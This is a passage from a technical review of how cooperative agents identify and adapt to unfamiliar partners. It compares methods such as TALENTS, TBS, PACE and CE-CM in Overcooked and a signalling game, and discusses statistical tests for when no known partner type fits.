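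The one-cluster version also scored higher than the 574 that GAMMA earned in the same kitchen after training with behaviour-preference cooks. The full system's similar scores here (866) and in the main test (842) suggest that the one-cluster version trained with the same cooks. If it did, about a quarter of TALENTS's lead over GAMMA in Open remains without any inference about the partner.

The three training families also allow a rough test of distribution shift, because agents trained with FCP or MEP partners meet an unfamiliar family in the test. Averaged over the four kitchens, TALENTS scored about 10% less after training with either of these families than after training with behaviour-preference cooks. The plain best response scored 31% less with FCP and 23% less with MEP. TALENTS was more robust than the plain best response, but GAMMA scored slightly higher after training with the unfamiliar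 families. Since GAMMA doesn't use fixed share, the robustness may come mostly from practising with generated partners.

### Why good predictions can lead to poor responses

The developers also claim that, with a truly new partner, the regret bound ensures that the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. Even if this were true, it might not help much. Suppose Bob trained with 20 of the 24 codes and Alice uses one of the other four. The closest code on his list differs from hers in two letters. If he decodes with it, he gets half the letters right and half wrong, so his average score is zero, the same as if he always passed.

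The claim also doesn't follow from the bound, which limits prediction loss, not reward. Suppose an agent in Counter Circuit has one decoder for passers, who leave onions on the counter for their teammate, and another for carriers, who take them round to the pot themselves. A new partner passes every onion but otherwise moves more like a carrier. In 100 steps she passes five onions. The passer decoder gives each of those passes a probability of 0.9 and each of her other 95 actions 0.7. The carrier decoder gives each pass 0.1 and each other action 0.8.

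The total log loss is 34.4 for the passer and 32.7 for the carrier, so the carrier predicts slightly better. An agent that follows the better predictor has no regret, but it plays the best response to a carrier and leaves five onions on the counter, which the best response to a passer would have picked up. Capping each loss at 1 makes this mistake more likely, because it limits the penalty for the only five actions that matter and so reduces the carrier's total to 26.2.

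To get from prediction to reward, one needs a further premise, for instance that the prediction is accurate in every situation. Yan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for E3T. Let ε be the largest difference between the predicted and true action probabilities in any state, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all actions. Let r be the highest possible reward per step and γ the discount. The best response to the predicted partner then earns at most

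2γεr / (1 − γ)²

less with the real partner than the best response to the real partner would. This is a demanding condition. If rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than r/(1 − γ) in total, so the result is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/(2γ). With the discount of 0.995 that TALENTS used in training, that is a quarter of one per cent. In the onion example the carrier's decoder is off by far more than that whenever she passes an onion.

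Goel and colleagues found a related gap between prediction and reward. Their agent plans with a language model and estimates the partner's current job with Bayes' rule. It interrupts its plan when the partner does something improbable for that job. They compared it with ProAgent, another language-model planner, which finishes its current task before replanning. In Open, the two agents identified the partner's job 79% and 78% of the time. But even when ProAgent's estimate was correct, it chose or continued a job that didn't complement the partner's in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for their agent.

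Comparing their agent with a version that has the same belief but no interruptions isolates the effect of interruptions better than comparing it with ProAgent, which differs in other ways. With one group of partners in the Open kitchen, interruptions raised the average score from 1,190 to 1,533 (a difference of 343, with a 95% interval of 75 to 601). Interruptions also clearly helped with one other group in that kitchen, but in the remaining five comparisons the interval for the difference included zero.

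### Decoders in unfamiliar situations

TALENTS avoids the encoder during play but still depends on a decoder, a neural network trained on the same recordings. The decoder's predictions can also fail in situations that the recordings don't cover. Weighting still has two advantages. First, the decoder takes only the current observation and z, while the encoder takes 50 steps of play, which can be unfamiliar in many more ways. Second, errors that all the clusters share cancel out. If every cluster gives the partner's action a probability of 0.02 when the right value is 0.5, they all have the same loss and their relative weights don't change.

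Errors that favour one cluster don't cancel. For example, the fetcher often stands still, which counts as evidence that she is a server because simulated servers are idle far more often than simulated fetchers. Exponential weighting with η at 1 and no cap gives odds of about 310,000 to 1 that she is a server, the same as ordinary Bayesian updating.

With a rate of 0.2 and losses capped at 1, but no sharing, the same evidence favours the fetcher by about 1.6 to 1. The cap matters most because it reduces the fetcher's loss on each idle step from 2.3 to 1, so the partner's 13 idle steps no longer outweigh her choice of onions and her active steps. This is partly luck, since the cap could just as easily have hidden useful evidence, as it did in the onion example.

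A sharing rate of 0.4 makes the inferred type depend on her most recent steps. If we leave out her choice of tasks, the server type takes the lead after about three idle steps in a row, and the fetcher type regains it after a single active step. The agent could switch between the two types several times while she decides which key to press.

The developers acknowledge that TALENTS can generalise only to partners who behave much like those in its training data. If a partner keeps taking actions to which every decoder assigns low probability, and every cluster's loss reaches the cap of 1, the gaps between the weights shrink by 40% with each step. But the order of the weights stays the same, so the agent keeps treating its partner as the type that already had the highest weight, however small the difference becomes.

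## What other ways are there to identify a partner?

TALENTS scores each type on the actions the partner takes. Other systems use different evidence, such as a second model's predictions, the ego agent's own partial view of the game, or a written summary of the partner's first 20 steps. Most of these systems still assume the partner resembles one from training, and only some of their tests include partners who don't.

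### Grouping partners by how well they play together

Ni and colleagues, who designed the signalling game, built TBS (Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection), which replaces the single generalist policy with several specialists. It starts from a pool of agent pairs, with the two agents in each pair trained together. The Overcooked pool had ten pairs, and each agent had its own random bonuses and penalties for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs would develop different habits.

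TBS then has to work out which partners can share a specialist. TALENTS groups partners whose latent vectors are close together. TBS swaps members between pairs and compares the scores:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

J(A₁, B₂) is the score when the first member of pair A plays with the second member of pair B. If swapping partners between the pairs does not lower the score, s is 1. Ni and colleagues limit s to values between 0 and 1. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs and chooses the number of groups. In Large Room, a kitchen where players have to walk far, the algorithm found three groups.

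Unlike an encoder trained to predict actions, TBS ignores differences that don't affect the score, such as which way a cook faces while waiting. But Gessler and colleagues showed that strangers can also score badly together because they end up in unfamiliar situations. TBS may therefore separate partners whom one specialist could have served.

In the signalling game, the grouping does not reduce the number of specialists needed. A Bob who reads the wrong code averages zero at best, so any two different codes have a similarity of 0, and each code needs its own specialist.

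### Choosing a cluster by comparing two models

TBS trains one best response for each cluster. It also trains recurrent networks to predict the partner's next task, such as taking an onion from a particular pile, from what the ego agent has observed so far. One network learns from each cluster, and a global network learns from all of them. During play, TBS calculates a distance for each cluster i:

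Dᵢ = Σₜ Σⱼ KL( Bernoulli(cᵢ,ₜ[j]) ‖ Bernoulli(c_global,ₜ[j]) )

Here cᵢ,ₜ[j] is the probability that cluster i's network assigns at time t to task j being next, and c_global,ₜ[j] is the global network's probability for the same task. At every step, TBS uses the best response for the cluster with the smallest distance. It makes the first choice in each episode at random because there is no evidence yet.

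This has a sound basis with familiar partners, because the best possible global prediction is an average of the cluster predictions, weighted by each cluster's posterior probability. Suppose fetchers choose an onion next with probability 0.8 and servers with probability 0.2, and the partner is 95% likely to be a fetcher given the evidence. A well-trained global network then predicts an onion with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, which is much closer to the fetcher network's 0.8 than to the server network's 0.2.

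With an unfamiliar partner, the global prediction may not be such an average. For example, if the global network has learned that idle cooks are usually servers, it might give an onion a probability of only 0.3 for the fetcher who often stands still. The divergence is then 0.53 for the fetcher network and 0.03 for the server network, so TBS treats her as a server.

Suppose she then picks up an onion. The two networks gave this action probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so a likelihood would now favour the fetcher by 4 to 1. TBS never compares the networks' predictions with what she did, so her choice affects the distances only if it changes their later predictions. The global network therefore has much the same role as an encoder, and TBS can make the same mistakes.

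Each cluster network learns only from games in which its partners play with their own specialist, while the global network also learns from mismatched pairs. This is a weakness when TBS starts with the wrong specialist, because the network for the partner's true cluster has not been trained on those partners playing with any other specialist.

### How well TBS plays

In the signalling game, Ni and colleagues trained pools of Alices of various sizes and tested each system with Alices from a separate pool. With a small pool, TBS did about as well as a single best response. As the pool grew, the single best response stopped adapting and TBS did better.

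However, the new Alices may have been using codes already in the pool. If every Alice settles on one of the 24 codes at random, a pool of 10 contains a new Alice's code 35% of the time, and a pool of 50 contains it 88% of the time. With a large pool, the game therefore mostly tests whether Bob can recognise a code he already has a specialist for.

The Overcooked experiments used seven layouts and ten held-out partners. TBS matched or beat the single best response in six layouts when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when their view was limited. Removing either the clustering or the selection step lowered scores. Changing the number of clusters from two to five made little difference, as did describing the partner's tasks in less detail.

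They then varied the pool size from 5 to 75 in Counter Circuit, the hardest layout, and tested with 25 held-out partners. Both systems improved with larger pools, but TBS was ahead at every size and gained more. Some of its lead may come from extra training. Ni and colleagues list 40 million training steps for a best response, and if each specialist received that many, an ensemble of three had three times as much training as the generalist.

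The held-out partners had new habits but were trained by the same method as the pool, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of partner. No people took part. The training labels also rest on the assumption that a partner never changes its mind halfway through a task or presses the wrong key, which suits simulated cooks better than people.

TBS generally did better when it summed the distances over a longer window, from 1 step up to the full 400-step episode. TALENTS relies on about the last five steps. But the held-out partners kept the same policy throughout, so a long window had little downside in this test.

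CBPR, the Bayesian baseline mentioned earlier, also has a specialist for each cluster. It matched the original teammate's actions more often than TBS did but scored lower, so TBS's higher score doesn't appear to come from identifying partners more accurately. But matching actions is a rough measure because it counts every step equally, including steps where all the specialists would do the same thing or where several actions are equally good.

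### Strategies from recorded human games

MESH, from Zhao and colleagues, derives its partner types from recorded games between people. It reduces each game to the order in which the two players performed seven kinds of task, such as placing an onion or serving soup. A hidden Markov model, which explains a sequence as the product of a few unseen states, compresses this record, and k-means groups games with similar state sequences. For each group, MESH estimates which events the players seemed to value, then trains a policy to pursue the same events with an imitation of those players as its partner.

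During play, MESH weights these policies by how well they predict the person's actions. But the policies have learned to earn reward, so even a policy with the right strategy may predict the person's hesitation and mistakes poorly.

MESH also assumes that a team does best when both members follow the same team strategy, which may give each of them a different job. But when Zhao and colleagues paired their policies with one another in simulation, some mismatched pairs did better than matched ones. TBS avoids this assumption by training a best response to each cluster.

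The people who tested MESH might not have resembled any simulated partner, which makes the study a harder test than Ni and colleagues' study. Teams did better with MESH in two kitchens, Cramped Room and Forced Coordination. But people preferred MESH only in Forced Coordination, and in Coordination Ring they preferred the agent trained with a single model of human play. Zhao and colleagues suspect that in some kitchens the policies for different strategies were much alike, which would leave little to gain from choosing the right one.

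### Recognising a team from a partial view

*RecBayes* uses a recurrent classifier to recognise known teams from the agent's own partial view. The classifier outputs a probability for each known combination of team and task, and the agent then blends the best responses to these combinations, weighted by their probabilities.

The experiments used two grid games, one about gathering food and one about surrounding prey. The largest version had 970,200 states, and the agent saw only the 5 × 5 area around it. The teams followed three scripts, and the tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach the target.

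The paper scales results so that random play gets 0 and one of the original teammates gets 1, and it counts anything above 0.90 as near-optimal. One version of the system reached this level in 10 of 12 settings and the other in 11. But random play is so slow that a system can score above 0.90 while being much slower than the original teammate. In the small food-gathering game with an unknown task, the first version took 13.0 steps, the original teammate took 6.9, and random play took 222.6. The first version therefore scored 0.97 despite taking almost twice as long as the teammate.

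A better comparison is with an agent that used the same learning method but knew the team and task in advance. It took 7.6 steps, so having to work out the task added about five. In the large hunting game, having to work out the task added far more, raising the total from 17.5 steps to 78.7. When only the team was unknown, RecBayes performed nearly as well as the informed agent in both games, even though the classifier identified teams more slowly than tasks. Misidentifying the team probably matters less because similar responses suit all three scripts, whereas misidentifying the task sends the agent to the wrong side of the target.

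The classifier's training data has the same weakness as the recordings of Bob's correct guesses. The agent recorded the data while it was learning to play with each team, so its own actions are also a clue to which team it was with. During play, the agent's actions come from a blend of policies, so this clue could mislead the classifier. The classifier still settled on the right answer in every setting, perhaps because the early recordings contain a lot of nearly random play.

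All the tests used known teams and tasks, and the paper explicitly leaves new teammates aside.

### Describing the partner to a language model

Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, use GPT-5 to classify the partner. The ego agent plays the first 20 steps of a 400-step Overcooked episode with a standard policy. A program then summarises the partner's behaviour in words, with details such as how long it stayed near the plates. GPT-5 receives this summary, a description of how each of five known types usually behaves, and the five most similar examples from a labelled database. For the rest of the episode, the ego agent uses the best response to the type that GPT-5 outputs.

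The five partner types were trained with extra rewards for filling pots, picking up plates, serving, all three, or none of these. Two simpler comparison methods are logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier that uses the same behavioural measurements as GPT-5, and PLASTIC, an older Bayesian system with hand-written likelihoods. Each cell lists accuracy, then average return.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
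|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with examples | 0.92 / 121 | 0.77 / 182 | 0.96 / 146 |
| GPT-5 without examples | 0.66 / 103 | 0.39 / 150 | 0.35 / 66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.96 / 130 | 0.69 / 201 | 0.81 / 140 |
| PLASTIC | 0.81 / 119 | 0.69 / 201 | 0.58 / 134 |
| Standard policy throughout | none / 46 | none / 190 | none / 44 |
| True type known from the start | 1 / 188 | 1 / 272 | 1 / 188 |

Logistic regression earns a higher return than GPT-5 in two of the three kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, GPT-5 is more accurate but earns less than both simpler methods, and slightly less than an agent that doesn't try to identify its partner. Most of these differences in return are small compared with the variation across the five runs.

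Without the five retrieved examples, GPT-5's accuracy in Coordination Ring falls from 0.96 to 0.35, so the examples may account for most of its accuracy. Comparing GPT-5 with a simple vote among the examples would show how much its reasoning adds, but Wallace and colleagues don't make that comparison.

They also varied the length of the opening phase in Coordination Ring. Accuracy was close to chance after 5 steps and nearly perfect after 20. Returns were also highest at 20 steps, because a longer opening leaves the agent playing the wrong policy for more of the game. But the opening takes up only 5% of the episode, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-5's return in this kitchen is 22% below that of an agent that knows the type from the start. Wallace and colleagues suggest that once a pair starts cooperating poorly, it can have trouble recovering.

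Every test partner was one of the five types, so the accuracies don't show what GPT-5 would do with a partner who fits none of them.

### Acting to find out

The standard policy in that opening phase isn't designed to reveal anything about the partner. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, describe PACE, which trains the agent to gather evidence deliberately. A classifier estimates which training partner the agent is playing with, and the agent's reward at each step becomes

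r + c × p(true partner | history)

where r is the ordinary reward and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct partner. The weight c shrinks to zero over the course of training. The bonus plays no part in use, when nobody can tell the agent who its partner is.

The version of the signalling game in which Bob sees the number only if he guesses shows why the bonus helps. His first guess loses half a point on average, so without the bonus, a Bob who hasn't yet learned to use the answer will learn to pass. But the answer raises the probability of the true code from 1/24 to 1/6. With c at 1, this increases the bonus by 0.125 in each of the 15 remaining rounds, or about 1.9 in total. That more than makes up for the lost half point, so Bob has a reason to guess even before he can use the answers, and guessing regularly gives him answers to learn from.

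Without the bonus, whether probing is worthwhile depends on how many rounds remain. If Alice never makes mistakes and Bob knows nothing about her code, a guess breaks even when two more rounds follow it and is worthwhile when three or more do. Over 16 rounds, he loses an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + 0 points by guessing on the first three new letters and finishes with about 12.2 points, compared with 13 when the game shows him every answer. Ma and colleagues similarly note that in their setting, the best policy for a short series of games may be to accept an imperfect response and explore less.

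PACE's agents gave up some early reward to learn about their opponents. In the simplified poker they played, players see each other's cards only if neither folds. PACE's agents saw a new opponent's cards in about 64% of their first ten games, compared with 60% for LILI's. Over 100 games, they averaged a reward of 0.047 per game, compared with 0.027 for the best rival method and 0.077 for a best response designed for each opponent.

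The benefit was larger in a version of Overcooked with nine recipes, where each partner handles only the ingredients for its favourite. A wall hides part of the kitchen, and the agent has to walk round it to see what its partner is doing, which earns no immediate reward. Over five episodes with each partner, PACE succeeded 55% of the time, while the other methods, including LIAM and LILI, succeeded about 10% of the time. Without the bonus, PACE still trained its classifier, but its success rate fell to 17% because the agent had stopped looking behind the wall and the classifier had little evidence.

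PACE's encoder is simpler than most. It turns each step into a vector and averages the vectors, first within each episode and then across episodes, so it loses the order of events. An Alice who swaps B and C after round 8 would look the same as one who chooses between the two codes at random, unless the observations include the round number. When Ma and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through a series of ten episodes, they used a separate rule to detect apparent changes from the agent's rewards and clear its memory. With this rule, PACE succeeded 44% of the time.

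The test partners in the kitchen had the same nine favourite recipes as the training partners and differed only in small habits, such as how often they acted at random. In a third game, where the agent and a teammate chase two prey, the prey followed paths not seen in training. PACE still did best there, closing about a quarter of the gap between the next-best method and a best response designed for each set of partners.

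### Estimating what a partner can do

A person who never picks up plates may be unable to lift them or may prefer other jobs. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a partner can do, because abilities carry over to new tasks more readily than strategies. Its method, CE-CM, describes a partner as a list with a one or a zero for each ability. An action has no effect if the partner lacks an ability it requires.

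CE-CM needs no training population. After each task, it samples 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities and uses a planner to simulate how the pair would have done the task if each list were correct. It keeps the lists whose simulated game is close enough to the real one. If it keeps 40 lists and 36 of them include handling plates, the estimated probability that the partner can handle plates is 0.9. The agent then plans the next task assuming the partner has each ability whose estimated probability is above 0.5.

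In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated person could overrule the robot's choices, and at first overruled about 75% of them. That share fell to below 30% for a fairly capable person and below 5% for a less capable one.

The results were weaker in a version of Overcooked with ten abilities. After five tasks, CE-CM still had about two of the ten wrong. It assigned fewer impossible jobs, but for two of the three kinds of partner, the share of overruled choices hardly changed. Many plans work equally well in this kitchen, so knowing what a partner can do isn't enough to predict which plan it will follow. In the signalling game, Bob would learn nothing from knowing Alice's abilities, because every Alice can send all four letters.

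The same ambiguity makes people hard to interpret. A person may have exactly the abilities on a list but play differently from the planner's simulation, and CE-CM then wrongly rejects the list. A second version, CE-CM-Div, simulates up to 50 different ways of doing the task for each list and keeps the list if any simulation resembles the real game.

Tisnikar and colleagues tested both versions on 225 recorded games in which 15 people cooked with a fixed assistant. The software blocked some of each person's actions, so the researchers knew the correct answer, which is rarely possible with human partners. Across three groups of games with different restrictions, CE-CM got 49%, 75% and 46% of the abilities wrong, while CE-CM-Div got 29%, 39% and 27% wrong. No agent used the estimates to play with the participants.

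The improvement is large, but the error rate is still high. People in the first group couldn't handle any of the three vegetables, and people in the third couldn't deliver dishes or handle either plate. Each restriction removes three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed a person could do everything would be wrong on 30% of the abilities, almost the same error rate as CE-CM-Div.

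## Can an agent tell that none of its types fits?

CE-CM, the method of Tisnikar and colleagues, can reject every list of abilities it tries, but a posterior over types can't rule out all of them. It only ranks the types against each other, so one can reach a high probability even when they all predict badly. Albrecht and colleagues warn that posterior beliefs are "no measure of truth". The weights that fixed share computes have the same limitation.

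Economists call a model misspecified if it rules out strategies that other players may use (*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, 2025). By this standard, almost any list of types a designer can write down is misspecified, including Bob's 24 codes. How much this matters for Bob depends on which partners he meets.

### Growing confident in a wrong code

Suppose the earlier Alice, who sends A for both 1 and 2, B for 3 and C for 4, never makes a mistake. Of Bob's 24 codes, the two closest to hers both have B for 3 and C for 4. One has A for 1 and D for 2, so it is wrong whenever the number is 2. The other swaps A and D, so it is wrong whenever the number is 1.

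With Bob's 10% error rate, every 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the first code by 27, and every 2 divides them by 27. Neither code is better in the long run, but after 16 rounds, 1 and 2 have come up equally often in only 14% of games. In 60% of games their counts differ by two or more, and Bob then favours one wrong code over the other by at least 729 to 1.

Under the usual rules, this confidence doesn't lower Bob's score on average. When A arrives, the number is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so guessing breaks even, as passing does. But suppose a wrong guess loses 2 points. Bob believes he reads A correctly nine times in ten, so he expects to gain 0.7 points per guess. He is actually right half the time, so he loses an average of half a point per guess. A arrives about eight times in a game, so his misplaced confidence can lower his score by about 4 points.

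### Counting the misses

Bob can check the leading code by comparing its miss rate with the 10% expected of the right code. Each of the two closest codes misses in about 25% of rounds, or about four times in 16 rounds and eight times in 32. The right code would miss four or more times in 16 rounds with a probability of about 0.07, and eight or more times in 32 rounds with a probability of about 0.012. A game of 16 rounds may therefore end before the misfit is clear.

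Bob's chances are worse than these figures imply, because the leading code is whichever of the two has missed less often. That code averages 2.9 misses in 16 rounds instead of 4. If Bob rejects it at four misses, he detects this Alice in about 30% of games. If he waits for five, he raises a false alarm in under 2% of games with an ordinary Alice, but detects this Alice in only 9%.

### An automatic test

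*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first presented in 2015) develops a more general test of whether a hypothesised type could have produced the partner's actions. The test also appears in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. It can be applied to a single type on the list or to a mixture of all the types weighted by their posterior probabilities, because the mixture also gives a probability for every action.

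At each point in the real history, the agent draws an imaginary action from the type, which gives it a reference sequence â to compare with the partner's actual sequence a. The test statistic is the average difference between their scores so far:

T(a, â) = (1/t) Σ_τ [z(a^τ) − z(â^τ)]

Here z is a score for how well a sequence fits the type, and a^τ is the sequence up to time τ. The agent draws more sequences from the type, for example 50, and calculates T for each. It then fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these values. The p-value is the height of this curve at the partner's T, divided by the height at its peak. The agent rejects the type if the p-value is below 0.01. This is stricter than a conventional p-value cutoff of 0.01, because on an ordinary bell curve the height falls to 1% of the peak about three standard deviations out, where the two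 tails together hold only 0.24% of the probability.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores and averaged the differences:

- The first divides the probability of the observed action by that of the type's most likely action. For Bob this is 1 for a match and 1/27 for a miss, so it averages 0.90 for the right code and 0.76 for a code that misses a quarter of the time.
- The second measures how close the probability of the observed action is to that of an action drawn from the type.
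- The third compares how often the partner takes each action overall with how often the type predicts it.

The third score would help with the Alice who uses A twice, since she sends A in half the rounds and never sends D. But it can't distinguish between one-to-one codes, because they all use each letter equally often.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also argue that, for any bounded scores, the fluctuations of T eventually follow a normal distribution, which the fitted curve can represent. Their proof treats the scores at different times as independent, although they are computed from overlapping stretches of play. The simulated sequences have the same overlap, so the fitted curve is probably more reliable than the proof. Neither limits the chance of at least one false alarm during a game in which the agent repeats the test at every step.

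The first experiments used partners whose action probabilities were random and who ignored everything the other player did. In 1,000 simulated games of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis, the test often made the right decision at nearly 100% of time steps. The third score did very badly on its own when the hypothesis was wrong, because random behaviours all have similar overall frequencies. Using 50 simulated sequences instead of 10 raised accuracy by up to 10%, and using 100 hardly helped further. A check took less than 10 milliseconds.

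Partners that adapt were harder to test. In the 78 two-player games from the study of priors, the test seldom rejected a correct type, but its accuracy with wrong types was mixed. The test does not choose the agent's actions, so it can miss differences that appear only after certain actions, as with the Alice who changes her code after two wrong guesses in a row. Accuracy improved significantly when the agent acted at random, especially with partners controlled by decision trees. It stayed fairly low with neural-network partners, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

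An agent can learn to probe its partner more purposefully than by random play without learning to conclude that the partner is unlike any it knows. Biswas and colleagues paired their salad-making agent with a partner that never acts. The agent still picked up an ingredient in every episode and tried more than one kind in 56% of them, but it held an ingredient for a median of 37 steps, waiting for a response.

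### A test that Bob can check every round

Repeating an ordinary test as data come in gives chance more opportunities to produce a rejection. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this problem. Their test is meant for tasks such as checking that an automated trader keeps to its risk policy, but it applies equally well to a partner's type. It compares the type π with an alternative π′ by multiplying one ratio for each action:

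M = Π π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

M is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the type at fair odds. If the partner follows π, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the agent rejects the type when M reaches 20. It can check M after every round without raising that limit.

The agent seldom knows the right alternative, but it can average M over several. For each of his 24 codes, Bob could use the 12 variants that change the letter for a single number. If a code has A for 1 and D for 2, the ratio for the variant with A for 2 grows by a factor of 27 each time the number is 2 and Alice sends A. One such round brings the average to about 2.4, and two bring it to about 61, which is enough to reject the code. Bob concludes that no code fits once he has rejected all 24. If Alice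 is using one of them, he has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it, and therefore at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that none fits.

With the Alice who uses A twice, he rejects the last code as soon as 1 and 2 have each come up twice. This takes 11 rounds on average.

| Bob's rule | False alarms with an ordinary Alice | Games of 16 rounds in which he catches the Alice who uses A twice |
|---|---|---|
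| Reject at four misses | 7% | 30% |
| Reject at five misses | 2% | 9% |
| Reject when M reaches 20 for every code | At most 5% | 87% |

The third rule does better because its alternatives describe this kind of misfit, in which the same number keeps getting the same wrong letter. It would do much worse if Alice instead erred at random in a quarter of rounds, because her errors would be spread over many variants.

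Small deviations also take longer to detect. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the expected detection time is at most

(ln b + C) / KL

where b is the threshold, C is the largest possible change in ln M in one step, and KL is the average divergence between the partner's behaviour and the type. In their simulations, a player mostly followed the expected policy but switched to another with a small probability ε. Detection time grew as 1/ε², so a partner who deviates half as often takes four times as long to detect. This held in a small football game and also in a predator-prey game where the monitor did not know ε and averaged over a range of values.

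The false-alarm guarantee requires exact probabilities for the type. A learned decoder only estimates them, so small errors may make M grow even with a familiar partner. A designer could instead set the threshold from data, by recording how badly the best type predicts each familiar partner and raising an alarm only when the prediction for a new partner is worse than for 99% of them. The system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* already calculates a loss for every type at every step, but uses these losses only to find the most likely type.

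### Wrong types that do no harm

A type can fail such a test and still lead to the best possible play. Albrecht and colleagues study when this happens by comparing two versions of HBA, one that always knows the partner's true type and one that relies on its own list of types. Suppose a designer can sort all situations into groups so that both versions start in the same group, no group mixes finished and unfinished tasks, and both versions have the same chance of moving from any group to any other. This relation is called a probabilistic bisimulation, and if it exists, both versions are equally likely to finish the task within any given number of steps.

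For example, an agent in Overcooked may assign its partner a type that takes onions from the left-hand pile, when she always takes them from the right. If both piles are equally far from the pot and neither route gets in the agent's way, the onions arrive at the same time and the agent should fetch a dish in either case. The type mispredicts which pile she uses every time, but this doesn't delay the soup, so the designer can group together kitchens that differ only in her choice of pile. If her real route runs past the dishes, however, the cooks may collide, and the designer can no longer treat the two kitchens as equivalent.

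A list of types can also be good enough for the agent to finish the task, but more slowly than the correct type would allow. Suppose the agent must choose the same side as a partner who alternates between left and right, starting with left. Its list contains "always right" and "left, right, right", repeated. Both types are wrong, but they correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then at the latest. If its only type is instead "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the wrong side every time and never finishes, although it expects to succeed in every round. Albrecht and colleagues call this second list critical.

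Existing software can check for a bisimulation, but the check requires the partner's true behaviour, so it can't help an agent that has just met its partner. A designer could run it in advance for a range of plausible partners. The result also applies only to tasks where only finishing counts, not to games like Bob's, where points accumulate.

### Widening the list

After a rejection, the agent can add types. Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. If that model is guaranteed to learn the true behaviour, the list of types eventually stops being critical.

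Bob could also widen his list from the start to all 4⁴ = 256 ways of assigning a letter to each number. But if he gives all 256 equal priors, he learns more slowly from ordinary Alices. After one round in which B stood for 3, he is only 52% sure that the next B means 3, compared with 81% if he considers only the 24 codes. He does better to give the 232 new assignments a combined prior of 5%. With an ordinary Alice, he is then still about 80% sure after that round. With the unusual Alice, the assignment that describes her still becomes more probable than each of the two closest codes after that code's second miss.

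A type that chooses letters at random rarely becomes more probable than the agent's other types, so it is an unreliable way to catch misfits, though it seems simpler. Its probability relative to a code with a 10% error rate rises by a factor of 7.5 on each miss and falls by a factor of 3.6 on each match, so it becomes more probable than the code only if more than 39% of rounds are misses.

An opponent can even exploit an agent's random type. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which a sender repeatedly offers to share some money and a receiver accepts or refuses. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or follows one of two self-interested rules. A more sophisticated sender opens with a generous offer, which convinces the receiver that it is random,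 and then offers much less. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low offers do little to change the receiver's belief. The receiver keeps accepting because refusing would have no effect on a random sender. The sophisticated sender ends up with 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

### Updating more slowly

Another response is to trust the list less throughout the game. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that an agent which underreacts to evidence can predict better than a Bayesian agent when the truth lies outside its model. Suppose Bob moves his beliefs only a small part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior after each round. With the Alice who uses A twice, his probabilities for the two closest codes stay near one half each, so he passes when she uses A but still reads B and C correctly.

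Slow updating is a disadvantage when the Bayesian agent would have learned the true state. In one example from the same paper, the Bayesian agent becomes certain of it, while the slower learner's belief in it settles at 17/24, or about 71%.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a competition agent that used this idea in bargaining. The agent estimated its opponent's discount factor, which measures how much the opponent minds delay, from a fixed grid of types. A single offer could move the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92. Pulling the weights partway back after each update cut the average error from 0.053 to 0.023 against an opponent whose type was not on the grid.

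### Falling back on a cautious policy

Albrecht and colleagues also suggest that an agent that keeps rejecting its types could switch to a maximin policy, which does as well as possible in the worst case. For Bob this means always passing, which guarantees him zero. In the version where a wrong guess loses 2 points, that is a poor choice even when he is right that none of his types fits. With the Alice who uses A twice, he loses an average of 0.25 points a round by guessing on A but gains 0.5 by guessing on B and C, so always passing would leave him 0.25 points a round worse off.

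Bob should pass only on the letter that has misled him. He gains 0.25 points a round by doing this after a correct alarm. After a false alarm with an ordinary Alice, he loses about 0.18 points a round, compared with 0.7 if he passed on everything. If he uses the third rule in the table, and correct and false alarms come equally early, the test raises his average score when more than about 4% of Alices are of the unusual kind. If he passed on everything after an alarm, the test would lower his average score however common they were.

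The right fallback also depends on what the other player wants. Alon and colleagues combine an anomaly detector with a policy that lowers a deceiver's payoff, for instance by quitting the game. In their simulations, this reduced exploitation and made payoffs more equal. But if the partner is cooperative and merely unfamiliar, quitting would hurt both players.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train a cautious policy for cooperation. During training, an adversary chooses the mixture of partners, so the policy must cope with the least favourable mixture instead of an assumed one. In experiments that included cooking tasks, it was more robust than policies trained by self-play, fictitious play or best-response learning. But its guarantee covers only mixtures of the partners available in training.

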